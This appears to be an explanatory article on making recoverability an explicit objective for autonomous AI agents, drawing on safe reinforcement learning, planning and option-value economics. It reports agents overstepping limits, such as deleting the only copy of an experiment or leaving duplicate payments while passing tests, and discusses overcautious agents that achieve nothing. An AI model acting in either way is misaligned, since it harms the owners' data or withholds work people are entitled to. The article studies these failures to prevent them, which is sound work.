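# Preserving recoverability as an explicit objective for autonomous agents

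## What it means for an agent's action to be recoverable

Recoverability is how fully, easily and reliably a given party can bring back what an action changed. Overwriting a file that has a version history is highly recoverable, while shredding the only signed copy of a contract is almost unrecoverable. The idea matters for autonomous agents, meaning software that receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. In 2026 these are mostly language models connected to tools that let them edit files, change databases, send messages and spend money. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

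Suppose two agents are both asked to free space on a full disk. One moves old data to an archive, and the other erases the data and its backup. An automatic check measures the free space and passes both. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still counted as solved. Should an agent's score also include how much its actions reduce the ability to recover later?

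"Recoverability" has a second meaning in the literature on agents. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses it for a system's ability to choose a sound place to resume after its own run has failed. An agent can be excellent at resuming its work and still have erased someone's disk.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the formal work on recoverability comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent is in some state (a description of its situation), takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one step.

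A Markov decision process combines these parts into one mathematical object, (S, A, p, r, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function p gives the probability of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state, and the reward function r gives the number the agent receives for that action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

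The remaining symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. An agent that collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has a return of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor γ of 0.99, where a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. With γ = 0, the agent pursues only the immediate reward. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in every state.

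Researchers use the same framework to train language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far and an action as the next token (a word or part of one). The reward is typically zero until the end, and γ is commonly set to 1. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses larger steps for coding agents, where an action is a whole response that calls a tool and the state is the prompt plus the history of calls and their outputs. The reward is a single 0 or 1 when the run finishes.

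In both versions the state is a transcript, which is a problem for recoverability. A transcript only grows, so formally no action leads back to an earlier state, not even reading a file. The disk, the database and the customer's inbox enter the state only through what the tools have returned. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates the agent's context from the outside world. An operator can always roll back the context by cutting it short, but can roll back the outside world only in part, depending on what the agent did there. A recoverability score has to measure the outside world.

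### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if somebody can afterwards restore the earlier state exactly. For example, an edit to a private file is reversible if the system saved a copy first. An action is compensable if nobody can undo it exactly but somebody can offset its effects with an acceptable amount of money and effort. A refund offsets a mistaken charge, although the customer was without the money for some days and the bank statement still shows both transactions. An action is irreversible if no available means can restore the earlier state or acceptably offset the effects. Sending a message becomes irreversible once a colleague has read it, because deleting it from the server doesn't make the colleague forget what it said.

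Zhai and colleagues trace this distinction to the saga pattern of 1987, a database technique that pairs the steps of a long transaction with compensating steps.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party restoring it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. *POLAR* (2026) recounts a looser test from classical planning, the part of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. Under this test, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. Suppose an agent publishes a salary list and removes it an hour later, after people have read it. If the state covers only the website's contents, the planning test makes the publication reversible.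 Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions it is irreversible, which is surely right. The planning test would give the same answer if the state included what people know, but few descriptions of real computer systems include that.

The difference between a reversible action and a compensable one can be very small. Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatically numbered rows in SQLite, a common database program, then deleted it, which left behind an empty internal bookkeeping table. Strictly, creating the table was therefore compensable rather than reversible, though few owners would mind the leftover table.

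Zhai and colleagues call an action irreversible when no compensation exists or when the cost of compensation is prohibitive, so the line between compensable and irreversible actions depends partly on someone's judgment of what is prohibitive. Payments can fall on either side. A shop that refunds on request makes a charge compensable, yet both Zhai and colleagues and Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, list settled payments as irreversible. The practical difference is whether someone on the receiving end will return the money. Waghmare and Sufi add a caution that applies to any tool with a refund command: the command's existence does not show that it bounds all the consequences of the charge.

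Whether an action is recoverable does not settle whether the agent should have taken it. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for, and side effects and irreversible actions overlap only partly. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that takes the shortest path across a room and breaks a vase it could have walked around, and another that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, but the omelette requires breaking eggs, so only the broken vase is a side effect. Other side effects are easy to reverse. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a benchmark of office tasks, includes a case in which the user asks for a reply to a customer's email and the agent may also comment on a linked internal ticket. The comment goes beyond the request, but in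 most ticket systems someone can delete it before it matters. An agent banned from all irreversible actions could not make the omelette. Banning all side effects instead would treat the comment as seriously as the broken vase.

### Who recovers, with what access, at what cost and by when

Whether an action is recoverable depends on who is trying to reverse it. An employee who empties a shared folder may have no way to restore it, even though an administrator at the same organisation can do so in a minute. Recovery also requires authority as well as information. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log may contain the complete earlier state without giving anyone the authority to write it back.

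Recoverability depends as much on the route used to recover something as on the authority to recover it. Waghmare and Sufi put drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to recover the text in several ways. Reopening the closed tab restored text from an unsaved plain text box word for word in Chromium and Firefox, but the box was empty in Safari. Opening the page's address afresh lost the text in all three browsers. Both routes recovered everything when the page had saved every change locally, but neither recovered anything from an unsaved rich-text editor. The browsers ran in different set-ups, so the experiment does not show that the browser caused the differences between them. The results are still a problem for any scheme that rates actions by name, since an agent would have issued the same "close tab" command each time.

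Recovery generally gets harder over time because copies expire. The rollback window is the period during which a service can still restore an earlier state. If a service keeps deleted files for thirty days, its users have a thirty-day rollback window, after which the deletion is permanent.

Restoring a saved copy can also destroy work that other people did after the agent acted. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the test program then restored the saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this returned the file exactly to its starting state and erased the second writer's change. Merging the changes instead removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits touched the same line, the merge procedure stopped and left the file unchanged. Restoring the saved copy immediately after the agent's edit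 would have done no harm, but the later restoration would still count as a perfect success if measured by recovered bytes.

Recoverability also depends on how likely recovery is to work. If nobody has ever restored anything from a backup, the chance that it will work when needed is unknown. The labels "reversible", "compensable" and "irreversible" are useful, but recoverability is a matter of degree, and the label that fits an action can change with the party, the recovery route and the date.

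### A worked example: freeing disk space

The disk from the opening makes a small Markov decision process. It has four states, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

| State | What exists | Steps back to LIVE | Task reward for going there from LIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | Data in place, backup held | 0 | 0 (the no-op) |
| ARCHIVED | Data in the archive | 1 | 0.6 |
| DELETED | Backup only | 3 | 0.9 |
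| WIPED | Neither data nor backup | No way back | 1.0 |

The agent starts in LIVE and can reach each of the other states in one step. Of the three actions, archiving earns the least because it is slow. Archiving and deleting are both reversible, but restoring from the archive takes one step, while restoring from the backup takes three. Deletion is also easier to make irreversible, since losing the backup turns DELETED into WIPED in one step. Wiping is irreversible, and no action in the example is merely compensable.

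Now let the agent care about the task and nothing else. It makes one move and the task ends, so the value of each action is simply its reward:

- Q(LIVE, do nothing) = 0
- Q(LIVE, archive) = 0.6
- Q(LIVE, delete) = 0.9
- Q(LIVE, wipe) = 1.0

The agent wipes the disk because that action has the highest value, 1.0. Wiping is the optimal policy for its reward, so the agent has made no error. Raising the discount factor would not change its choice. A higher discount factor gives more weight to later rewards, but here every reward arrives on the first step, and no later reward depends on the data still existing. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore makes the same choice as one with γ = 0. A more capable planner would only find the wipe more reliably.

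The agent prefers wiping to deleting by only 0.1, so it would spare the backup if the penalty for wiping exceeded the penalty for deleting by more than 0.1. Getting it to archive would take a larger difference in penalties, because it prefers deleting to archiving by 0.3.

A better reward function can penalize an agent for losing data, but only in the ways its designer thought of. Designers often discover the other ways by watching the agent make the mistake, which can be too late. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward was wrong, where correcting the reward afterwards does not repair the equipment.

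### Four approaches

Four approaches are meant to protect recoverability without requiring the designer to foresee every loss. Reversibility methods in safe reinforcement learning keep the agent out of states from which it could not return to an earlier state, usually the one it started in. Relative reachability, introduced by Krakovna and colleagues, lowers the agent's reward more the harder its actions make it to reach other states, compared with a baseline such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, lowers the reward more the further an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Operational practice changes the agent's surroundings instead of its reward, using backups, rollback windows and compensating actions so that people can repair the agent's mistakes.

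## The case for scoring recoverability apart from task success

All four approaches rest on an argument with four premises:

1. The objective that people give an agent may be wrong or incomplete.
2. People often find the error later and correct it.
3. A correction helps only if the right outcome is still attainable.
4. A task-success score does not measure whether it is.

If the premises hold, lost recoverability deserves a score of its own.

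Turner and colleagues argue for this by treating reward design as an iterated game, one with repeated rounds. The designers supply a reward function and the agent pursues it. The designers then see what went wrong and supply a better one, which the agent pursues starting from the state in which it left the world. A good agent does well over all the rounds, judged by the reward function the designers should have written at the start. An agent that destroys something needed in the second round for a small gain in the first has done badly, even if its first score was perfect.

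### How well the premises hold

An incomplete objective can do more harm the harder an agent pursues it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward covers only some of them. In one example, the designer of a content recommendation system values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but limited resources keep the sum of their squares at 100 or less. The best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, the agent does best by raising both to about 7.1 and cutting the other two to zero. This raises the agent's score from 10 to about 14.1 but lowers the designer's total from 20 to about 14.1.

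Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens when people correct the agent at regular intervals. If the agent might ruin something valuable for a tiny gain, the safest choice is to switch it off at once, which achieves nothing. Corrections guaranteed improvement if the agent wasted no resources and changed the world slowly compared with how fast people react. A software agent easily breaks the second condition, because it can wipe a disk in seconds and the owner may not notice for a month. Corrections led to the best possible outcome if, between corrections, the agent also left everything missing from its reward unchanged. That is hard to arrange because nobody has a complete list of what is missing.

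Nobody knows in advance what a correction will require, so it isn't obvious what the agent should preserve. Turner and colleagues argue that many objectives depend on the same things. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor. An agent that keeps many arbitrary goals achievable will often keep the right one achievable too, although something needed for only one unusual goal would get little protection.

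Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent's objective is wrong. They treat the current task as the first of several in the same environment. If an agent breaks a vase while carrying a box, it can't put flowers in that vase later, even if its instructions about the box were perfect. The case for recoverability therefore holds even when the objective is correct, as long as people will want other things afterwards.

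There is good evidence that task success can hide unrepaired errors. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on three benchmarks and let other agents continue from just after each error. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, 84 of these runs passed the task's own tests, but 40 of the 84 left the original error in place, including some that left a duplicate payment. AppWorld is one of the stricter benchmarks, since its tests check for unwanted changes to the database. Of the twelve other benchmarks that Dokme and colleagues compared with theirs, ten check for side effects only partly or not at all.

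A recoverability score has to grade what people could still repair as well as what is already wrong, so checking for side effects is not enough. A duplicate payment does damage, but someone may be able to refund it. Losing a backup harms nobody on the day it happens, but it removes the remedy for a later mistake.

Dokme and colleagues also tested whether each error could be repaired. They repaired 57, proved from the software's code that 15 could not be repaired, and could not settle the other 57. In the runs where they could find exactly when repair became impossible, the mistaken action itself had made it impossible, so a safeguard that started only after someone noticed a problem would have come too late.

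People also cannot rely on agents to clean up afterwards. The best model that Dokme and colleagues tested completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with guidance on the repair. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined agents whose code had failed partway through a series of changes. In 30 of 143 cases, the agent's attempt to recover caused harm that remained at the end of the run.

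### Option value

Economists studied the same problem in the 1970s, for losses of forests and other natural assets. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) analysed irreversible decisions with uncertain consequences. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make too many irreversible decisions, even if they are indifferent to risk.

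Suppose deleting some old data frees space worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the data will turn out to be worth 8, and otherwise it is worthless.

| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete now | 1 |
| Keep for good | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 |
| Wait, find out, then choose | 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 |

A planner who compares only the first two rows will delete the data. Waiting is better because the planner can keep the data in the one case in ten where it is valuable and delete it in the other nine. Deleting now forfeits 0.7, which is the option value, also called quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form:

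option value = E[max(delete, keep)] − max(E[delete], E[keep]) = 1.7 − 1 = 0.7

E denotes expected value. The first term is the value of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the value of choosing before they are known.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this amount as a shadow tax on the irreversible action. A planner who ignores the chance to learn can still reach the right decision by subtracting the tax from that action's value. In the example, the tax lowers the value of immediate deletion from 1 to 0.3. A penalty for lost recoverability has the same effect in an agent's reward.

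The option value is 0.7 only if waiting loses nothing and the answer is sure to arrive. If storage costs 0.5, waiting is worth 1.2 and is still better than deleting now, but at any cost above 0.7 the agent should delete now. Delay can also make the deletion less useful, perhaps because the full disk is holding up other work. If deleting later is worth only 0.2, waiting is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.98, slightly less than deleting now. A 50% chance of learning the answer in time halves the option value to 0.35, and no chance reduces it to zero. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that damage may grow during the delay, as it does with global warming.

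Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. In such cases, the chance to learn favours some action now. But they argue that research can often supply the information without the irreversible step. Agents can often learn what they need without acting irreversibly too, by asking the data's owner or trying a deletion on a copy.

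The value of keeping options open varies widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, and a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake in which the cost of committing early was more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the rule favouring delay holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits between the present and the future. These results don't provide a standard figure for agents, but they show that a fixed penalty for every irreversible action would be wrong, because the loss depends on what people may learn and how soon.

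### Would a correct reward already include this?

An agent that calculated the 1.7 would wait even without a penalty, and adding one would count the same loss twice. Fisher and Hanemann accept that option value is not a separate benefit to add to an analysis that already accounts for future information.

But an agent with a reward for free disk space has neither the 10% nor the 8 that the calculation needs. The recoverability score corrects for what the reward leaves out, so the score's weight should shrink as the reward improves. Turner and colleagues interpret the penalty weight λ in roughly this way, as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be. The argument from later tasks is harder to dismiss, because even a reward that describes today's task correctly can leave out tomorrow's.

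### Are permissions and hard constraints enough?

In their work on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues accept that forbidding dangerous actions works well when people know exactly what the agent must avoid. Turner and colleagues argue that designers cannot assume they know every constraint that matters. The usual fix is to forbid a broader set of actions, but this also blocks useful work. For example, a ban on all irreversible actions would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

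Waghmare and Sufi point out that permission to call a tool does not establish that anyone can undo a mistake made with it. For example, an agent that cleans up disks needs permission to delete files. Once it has that permission, the access rules allow both deleting and archiving, and do not favour archiving. Operators should still use access rules to block losses they can name in advance. The recoverability score is for choosing among the actions those rules allow.

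### Tasks that require destruction

Some tasks cannot succeed without destroying something. A company may have to erase a customer's personal data on request, and an administrator should destroy a leaked access key. A recoverability score that blocked these tasks would be useless. Arrow and Fisher argued that people should count an action's benefits as smaller if it is irreversible, then weigh them against the costs as usual, so an irreversible action can still be justified.

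When an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, a penalty for irreversible effects is enough if its size is right. Krakovna and colleagues want the penalty to outweigh the few seconds saved by walking through a vase, but not the much larger reward for breaking the eggs. The penalty must also grow with the damage. They note in a 2020 paper that a reward for being able to return to the starting state fails this test. The agent loses the same amount whether it breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire, since neither can be undone, so after the first egg this reward gives it no further reason to be careful.

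When a customer asks for their personal data to be erased, they are asking for it to be unrecoverable. An agent that kept a hidden copy would score well on recoverability but fail the task. The scoring should exempt the records named in the request and still penalize every other loss, such as damage to another customer's records. The principal should define the exemption, because an agent that could define its own could easily avoid the penalty.

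Even when an agent has to destroy something, some ways of doing it are usually better than others. Waiting to revoke a leaked key, for example, gives an attacker more time to use it, and that harm can easily outweigh anything the administrator might learn in the meantime. The agent should permanently disable the old key, but it can still issue a replacement first so that legitimate services don't lose access.

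### The price of caution

An agent that does nothing will usually destroy nothing, so it can score very well on recoverability while being useless. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, but doing so ended the episode and removed the chance to pursue any other goal. The scaled penalty for losing that chance was λ, so finishing earned a net 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Caution also takes up people's time in real systems. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs, they found that a cautious policy would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run.

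Caution can keep an agent from completing work, which is a good reason to report recoverability beside task success instead of replacing one with the other. An operator can then see how much work the caution prevented and decide whether the protection was worth it. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, since an idle agent can let a backup expire.

### Penalty, constraint or priority

Designers can combine the two scores in three main ways. Let r be the task reward and L the recoverability lost.

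- A penalty maximises r − λL, so a large enough gain on the task can justify a loss.
- A constraint maximises r while keeping L at or below a limit δ.
- A strict priority ordering, also called a lexicographic ordering, makes L as small as possible and uses r only to break ties.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares the same three rules using risk and cost. The disk example from the previous section, with invented values for L, shows how the rules differ.

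| Action | Task reward r | Loss L | r − λL, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Delete, keep backup | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wipe data and backup | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With this penalty, the agent archives. With a constraint of δ = 0.5, it deletes, because loss within the limit is not penalized. Giving recoverability strict priority makes the agent do nothing, since even archiving loses a little recoverability, and a penalty with λ above 6 also makes it do nothing.

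A penalty suits ordinary work in which losses are a matter of degree, such as clearing disks or making omelettes. A constraint suits a loss that people can identify in advance and that no routine task could justify, such as deleting the last backup. The constraint should apply to every run, because if δ limits only the average loss, the best policy may choose its actions at random, as Shakerinava and colleagues note of constrained problems in general. With an average limit of 0.2, the agent in the table does best by archiving with probability 0.75 and deleting with probability 0.25.

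Strict priority is appropriate only when no gain on the task could make up for the loss, and Shakerinava and colleagues expect such cases to be less common in practice. People's ability to stop and correct the agent is a good candidate for strict priority, because every later correction depends on it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design that ranks deference to people first, then a working off-switch, truthfulness, low impact and finally the task. The design caps the task reward and sets the weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of safety. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that learn policies under such orderings and uses them to impose safety constraints.

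An agent can also put task success first and use recoverability to break ties. This suits tasks that require destruction. Among the methods that erase a customer's records completely, for example, the agent chooses the one that does the least damage to everything else. It also suits tasks with a pass-or-fail test. If archiving, deleting and wiping would all free enough space to pass, the agent chooses archiving without reducing task success.

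## Reversibility in safe reinforcement learning: can the agent get back?

The disk example has so far used invented numbers for lost recoverability. The simplest way to calculate them is to ask how hard it would be to return to the state in which the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all policies. The discount factor γ need not equal the one that the agent applies to its rewards. R is 1 if the agent is already in y, shrinks with every extra step and is 0 if there is no way to get there. The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(new state; starting state), and the agent maximises its task reward minus λ times this penalty. With γ = 0.9, the disk example gives these values:

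| New state | Steps back to LIVE | R(new state; LIVE) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ARCHIVED | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| DELETED | 3 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.271 |
| WIPED | No way back | 0 | 1 |

With λ = 1, deleting is worth 0.9 − 0.271 = 0.629 and archiving is worth 0.5, so the agent deletes the data and keeps the backup. It archives the data if λ is between about 1.75 and 6, and does nothing if λ is higher.

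Without the discount (γ = 1), R is the probability of ever getting back, so archiving and deleting both have a penalty of 0, and the agent deletes no matter how large λ is. Even with the discount, the penalty for deletion is too small, because R is calculated for the best route back and leaves out the chance that someone loses the backup first.

The steps back are easy to count by hand in a world of four states, but in a larger one the hard part is finding out whether a way back exists.

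### When the rules are known: classical planning

Planning researchers usually assume they have an exact description of what each action does. In STRIPS, a common planning language, a state is a list of facts. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand, facts it makes true and facts it makes false. *POLAR* credits Faber and colleagues with the planning test given earlier, which checks only whether some later sequence of actions restores the old state.

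*POLAR* also credits Chrpa and colleagues with distinguishing uniform from non-uniform reversibility. An action is uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it wherever the agent took it. For example, toggling a setting a second time always undoes the first toggle. Reversibility is non-uniform if the action can always be undone, but how to undo it depends on the state in which the agent took it. For example, a file moved into an archive folder has to go back to whichever folder it came from. A tool's designer can write a uniform undo once and reuse it, but a non-uniform undo works only if the agent recorded the earlier state before acting.

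Checking whether an action is reversible in a given state is itself a planning problem, with the new state as the start and the old state as the goal. In the worst case it is as hard as STRIPS planning in general, which is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion states, and the shortest way back may pass through a large share of them. Searching only for short ways to undo an action is easier. With 20 available actions, there are 8,000 possible three-step sequences, which a computer can try in moments.

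### A way home with a set probability

Agents often don't know the rules of their environment and have to explore to learn them. Earlier exploration algorithms had strong guarantees, but most of these guarantees assumed ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems violate this assumption; a robot helicopter, for example, cannot fly home after it crashes.

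Their agent has a home state and a safety level δ. An operator may recall it at a random time T, and it then switches from exploring to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy satisfies

E[P(the agent gets home from the state it is in at time T)] ≥ δ

The average covers both luck along the way and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

A single return policy has to work in every version of the world that the agent thinks possible. Suppose the agent is certain that a path home exists, but thinks it equally likely to lie to the north or the south and cannot find out which. A test that checked only whether a path exists would classify the trip as safe, although the agent might well go the wrong way. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that safety is a property of whole policies, not of single actions. An action can be acceptable once but ruinous if repeated,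 so no list of forbidden actions can capture the constraint.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. It converts each 3SAT problem into a map where each passage on the agent's way home is open only if a particular variable is true, and the agent doesn't know the values. The agent therefore has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution.

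To get around this, Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter constraint that a computer can check quickly. Their algorithm plans using the average of the possible worlds and subtracts a correction that grows with the agent's uncertainty about each step. It first finds the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that keeps the probability of return above δ. Every policy it accepts is δ-safe, but it rejects some safe ones. In one small grid, it overestimated the chance of getting stuck by a factor of two.

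They tested the algorithm on a simulated rover exploring 2 km by 1 km of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain, measured as the fall in the entropy of its height map.

| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
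|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore increased exploration, but more caution beyond that point reduced it. No one would send a real rover out with δ = 0.70, and guaranteed return (δ = 1) was impossible on this terrain. The result also depended on accounting properly for uncertainty. When the rover planned as if the average world were the true one, it did as badly at δ = 0.98 as with no constraint.

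*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents a later method that also requires the agent to be able to return. The agent predicts which unvisited states are safe and enters only those from which it can safely return to states it already knew to be safe. The set of states known to be safe grows as the agent learns.

### Learning to reset

Robots that learn by trial and error need someone to put everything back after each attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained the agent to do this itself. It learns two policies at once, a forward policy for the task and a reset policy that earns reward for returning to the starting conditions. They work together as follows:

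1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function, Q_reset, estimates how well the agent could get back after that action.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent does not take the action and the reset policy takes over. This is an early abort.
4. After each attempt, the reset policy tries to bring the agent back to the start.
5. If it fails a set number of times in a row, a person resets the environment by hand. This is a hard reset.

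If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset is the estimated probability of getting back. Moldovan and Abbeel constrained a similar quantity, but here the agent learns it from experience and needs no map.

In a small gridworld, raising the abort threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without making the task take longer. Eysenbach and colleagues then tested their method on simulated robots. One robot had to push a puck to a target but could knock it out of reach. With their method, it eventually earned the same reward as with ordinary training, with half as many hard resets. A running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets as with ordinary training. It also ended with a substantially higher reward because it spent less time stranded at the bottom.

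This method depends on a good estimate of Q_reset. With a single neural network estimating it, the puck-pushing agent failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets, so Eysenbach and colleagues normally used 20 networks and compared their estimates. Even these estimates are poor early in training, because the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. Such failures are tolerable in a simulator but not when the agent has access to the only copy of a company's records.

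A tester could estimate a software agent's probability of return by running it on a copy of the system, stopping it at random moments, and counting how often a script or second agent manages to restore the starting state. If 18 of 20 attempts succeed, the estimate is 0.9, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.99. The copy also leaves out the people affected, such as a customer who has already read a message.

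The tester also has to decide what counts as a return to the start. Eysenbach and colleagues could read the exact state from the simulator and accepted any state close enough to the start. A real robot relies on noisy sensors and may mistake a damaged scene for the original one. A software agent can make the same mistake if it checks the names of the files in a folder but not their contents.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) built on these ideas with PAINT, a method that trains a classifier to detect whether the agent's current state is irreversible. The agent uses the classifier's output to determine when it needs a person's help. Other later work dropped the goal of returning to the starting state.

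### Retreating to somewhere safe

A full reset is often unnecessary. If a robot reaching into a fridge is about to tip over a carton of milk, it only needs to move its arm away from the carton, not return to its starting position. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a recovery policy that moves the agent to a nearby safe state.

People first label certain states as violations, such as hitting a wall. A safety critic then estimates the discounted probability that the agent will later commit one:

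Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. When the task policy proposes an action whose risk is above a set limit, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic first learns from recorded violations, so the agent doesn't have to discover every danger by causing an accident.

The handover creates a training problem. If the recovery policy replaces a dangerous move that the task policy proposed, the task policy could keep proposing such moves without learning what happens when it does. Thananjeyan and colleagues solved this by recording each outcome as the result of the action the task policy proposed, so it learns that its dangerous proposals only lead to a retreat.

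The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five earlier ones in six simulated environments, including one where a robot had to pull out a block without toppling its neighbours. Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's in simulation, and 3 times as high on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using camera images.

These are large gains, but the method protects only against violations that people have labelled, so it would not stop an agent from losing a backup that nobody thought to label. "Recovery" also has a narrow meaning here, since the recovery policy acts before anything breaks and does not repair damage afterwards.

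### Learning which state comes first

An agent can find irreversible actions without any labels by learning which way time runs, much as people can usually tell that a film is running backwards when a broken vase reassembles itself. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to give each state a number h, called its potential. Training maximizes the average rise in h from each state to the next, while a second term keeps h from growing without limit. Two states get the same potential if agents move between them equally often in both directions, because the rises and falls cancel out. If agents only ever move one way, the later state gets a higher potential.

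The rise in potential then serves as a penalty:

r − λ max(h(s′) − h(s), 0)

In a 7 × 7 gridworld with vases, h stayed level as the agent moved around and jumped whenever the agent broke a vase. The jumps were of similar size, so the network had in effect learned to count broken vases. In Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

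With λ = 4, the penalized agent broke fewer vases but reached its goal less often. Part of that drop may have been unavoidable, because Rahaman and colleagues did not ensure that every layout had a route to the goal that avoided the vases.

What the network learns depends on whose behaviour it is trained on. If it learned from a craftsman who mends pottery, it would give mended pots a higher potential than broken ones and treat breaking them as going backwards. Rahaman and colleagues avoided this by training on random actions, which almost never mend anything. But random actions explore complicated environments poorly, and an agent shouldn't take them in a live database.

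Clocks also interfere with this method. When Rahaman and colleagues added a steadily rising time signal to the vase world, the potential rose with it and every step looked somewhat irreversible, though most of the jumps for broken vases were still visible. Software has many such signals, including timestamps, log files and the agent's own transcript. Anyone applying the method to a tool-using agent would have to remove them first.

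Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, turned the idea into a yes-or-no question by training a network to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. They defined an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of ever returning to the state in which the action was taken. The network estimates a quantity that is easier to estimate, the probability that the earlier state will appear after the new one when a run contains both.

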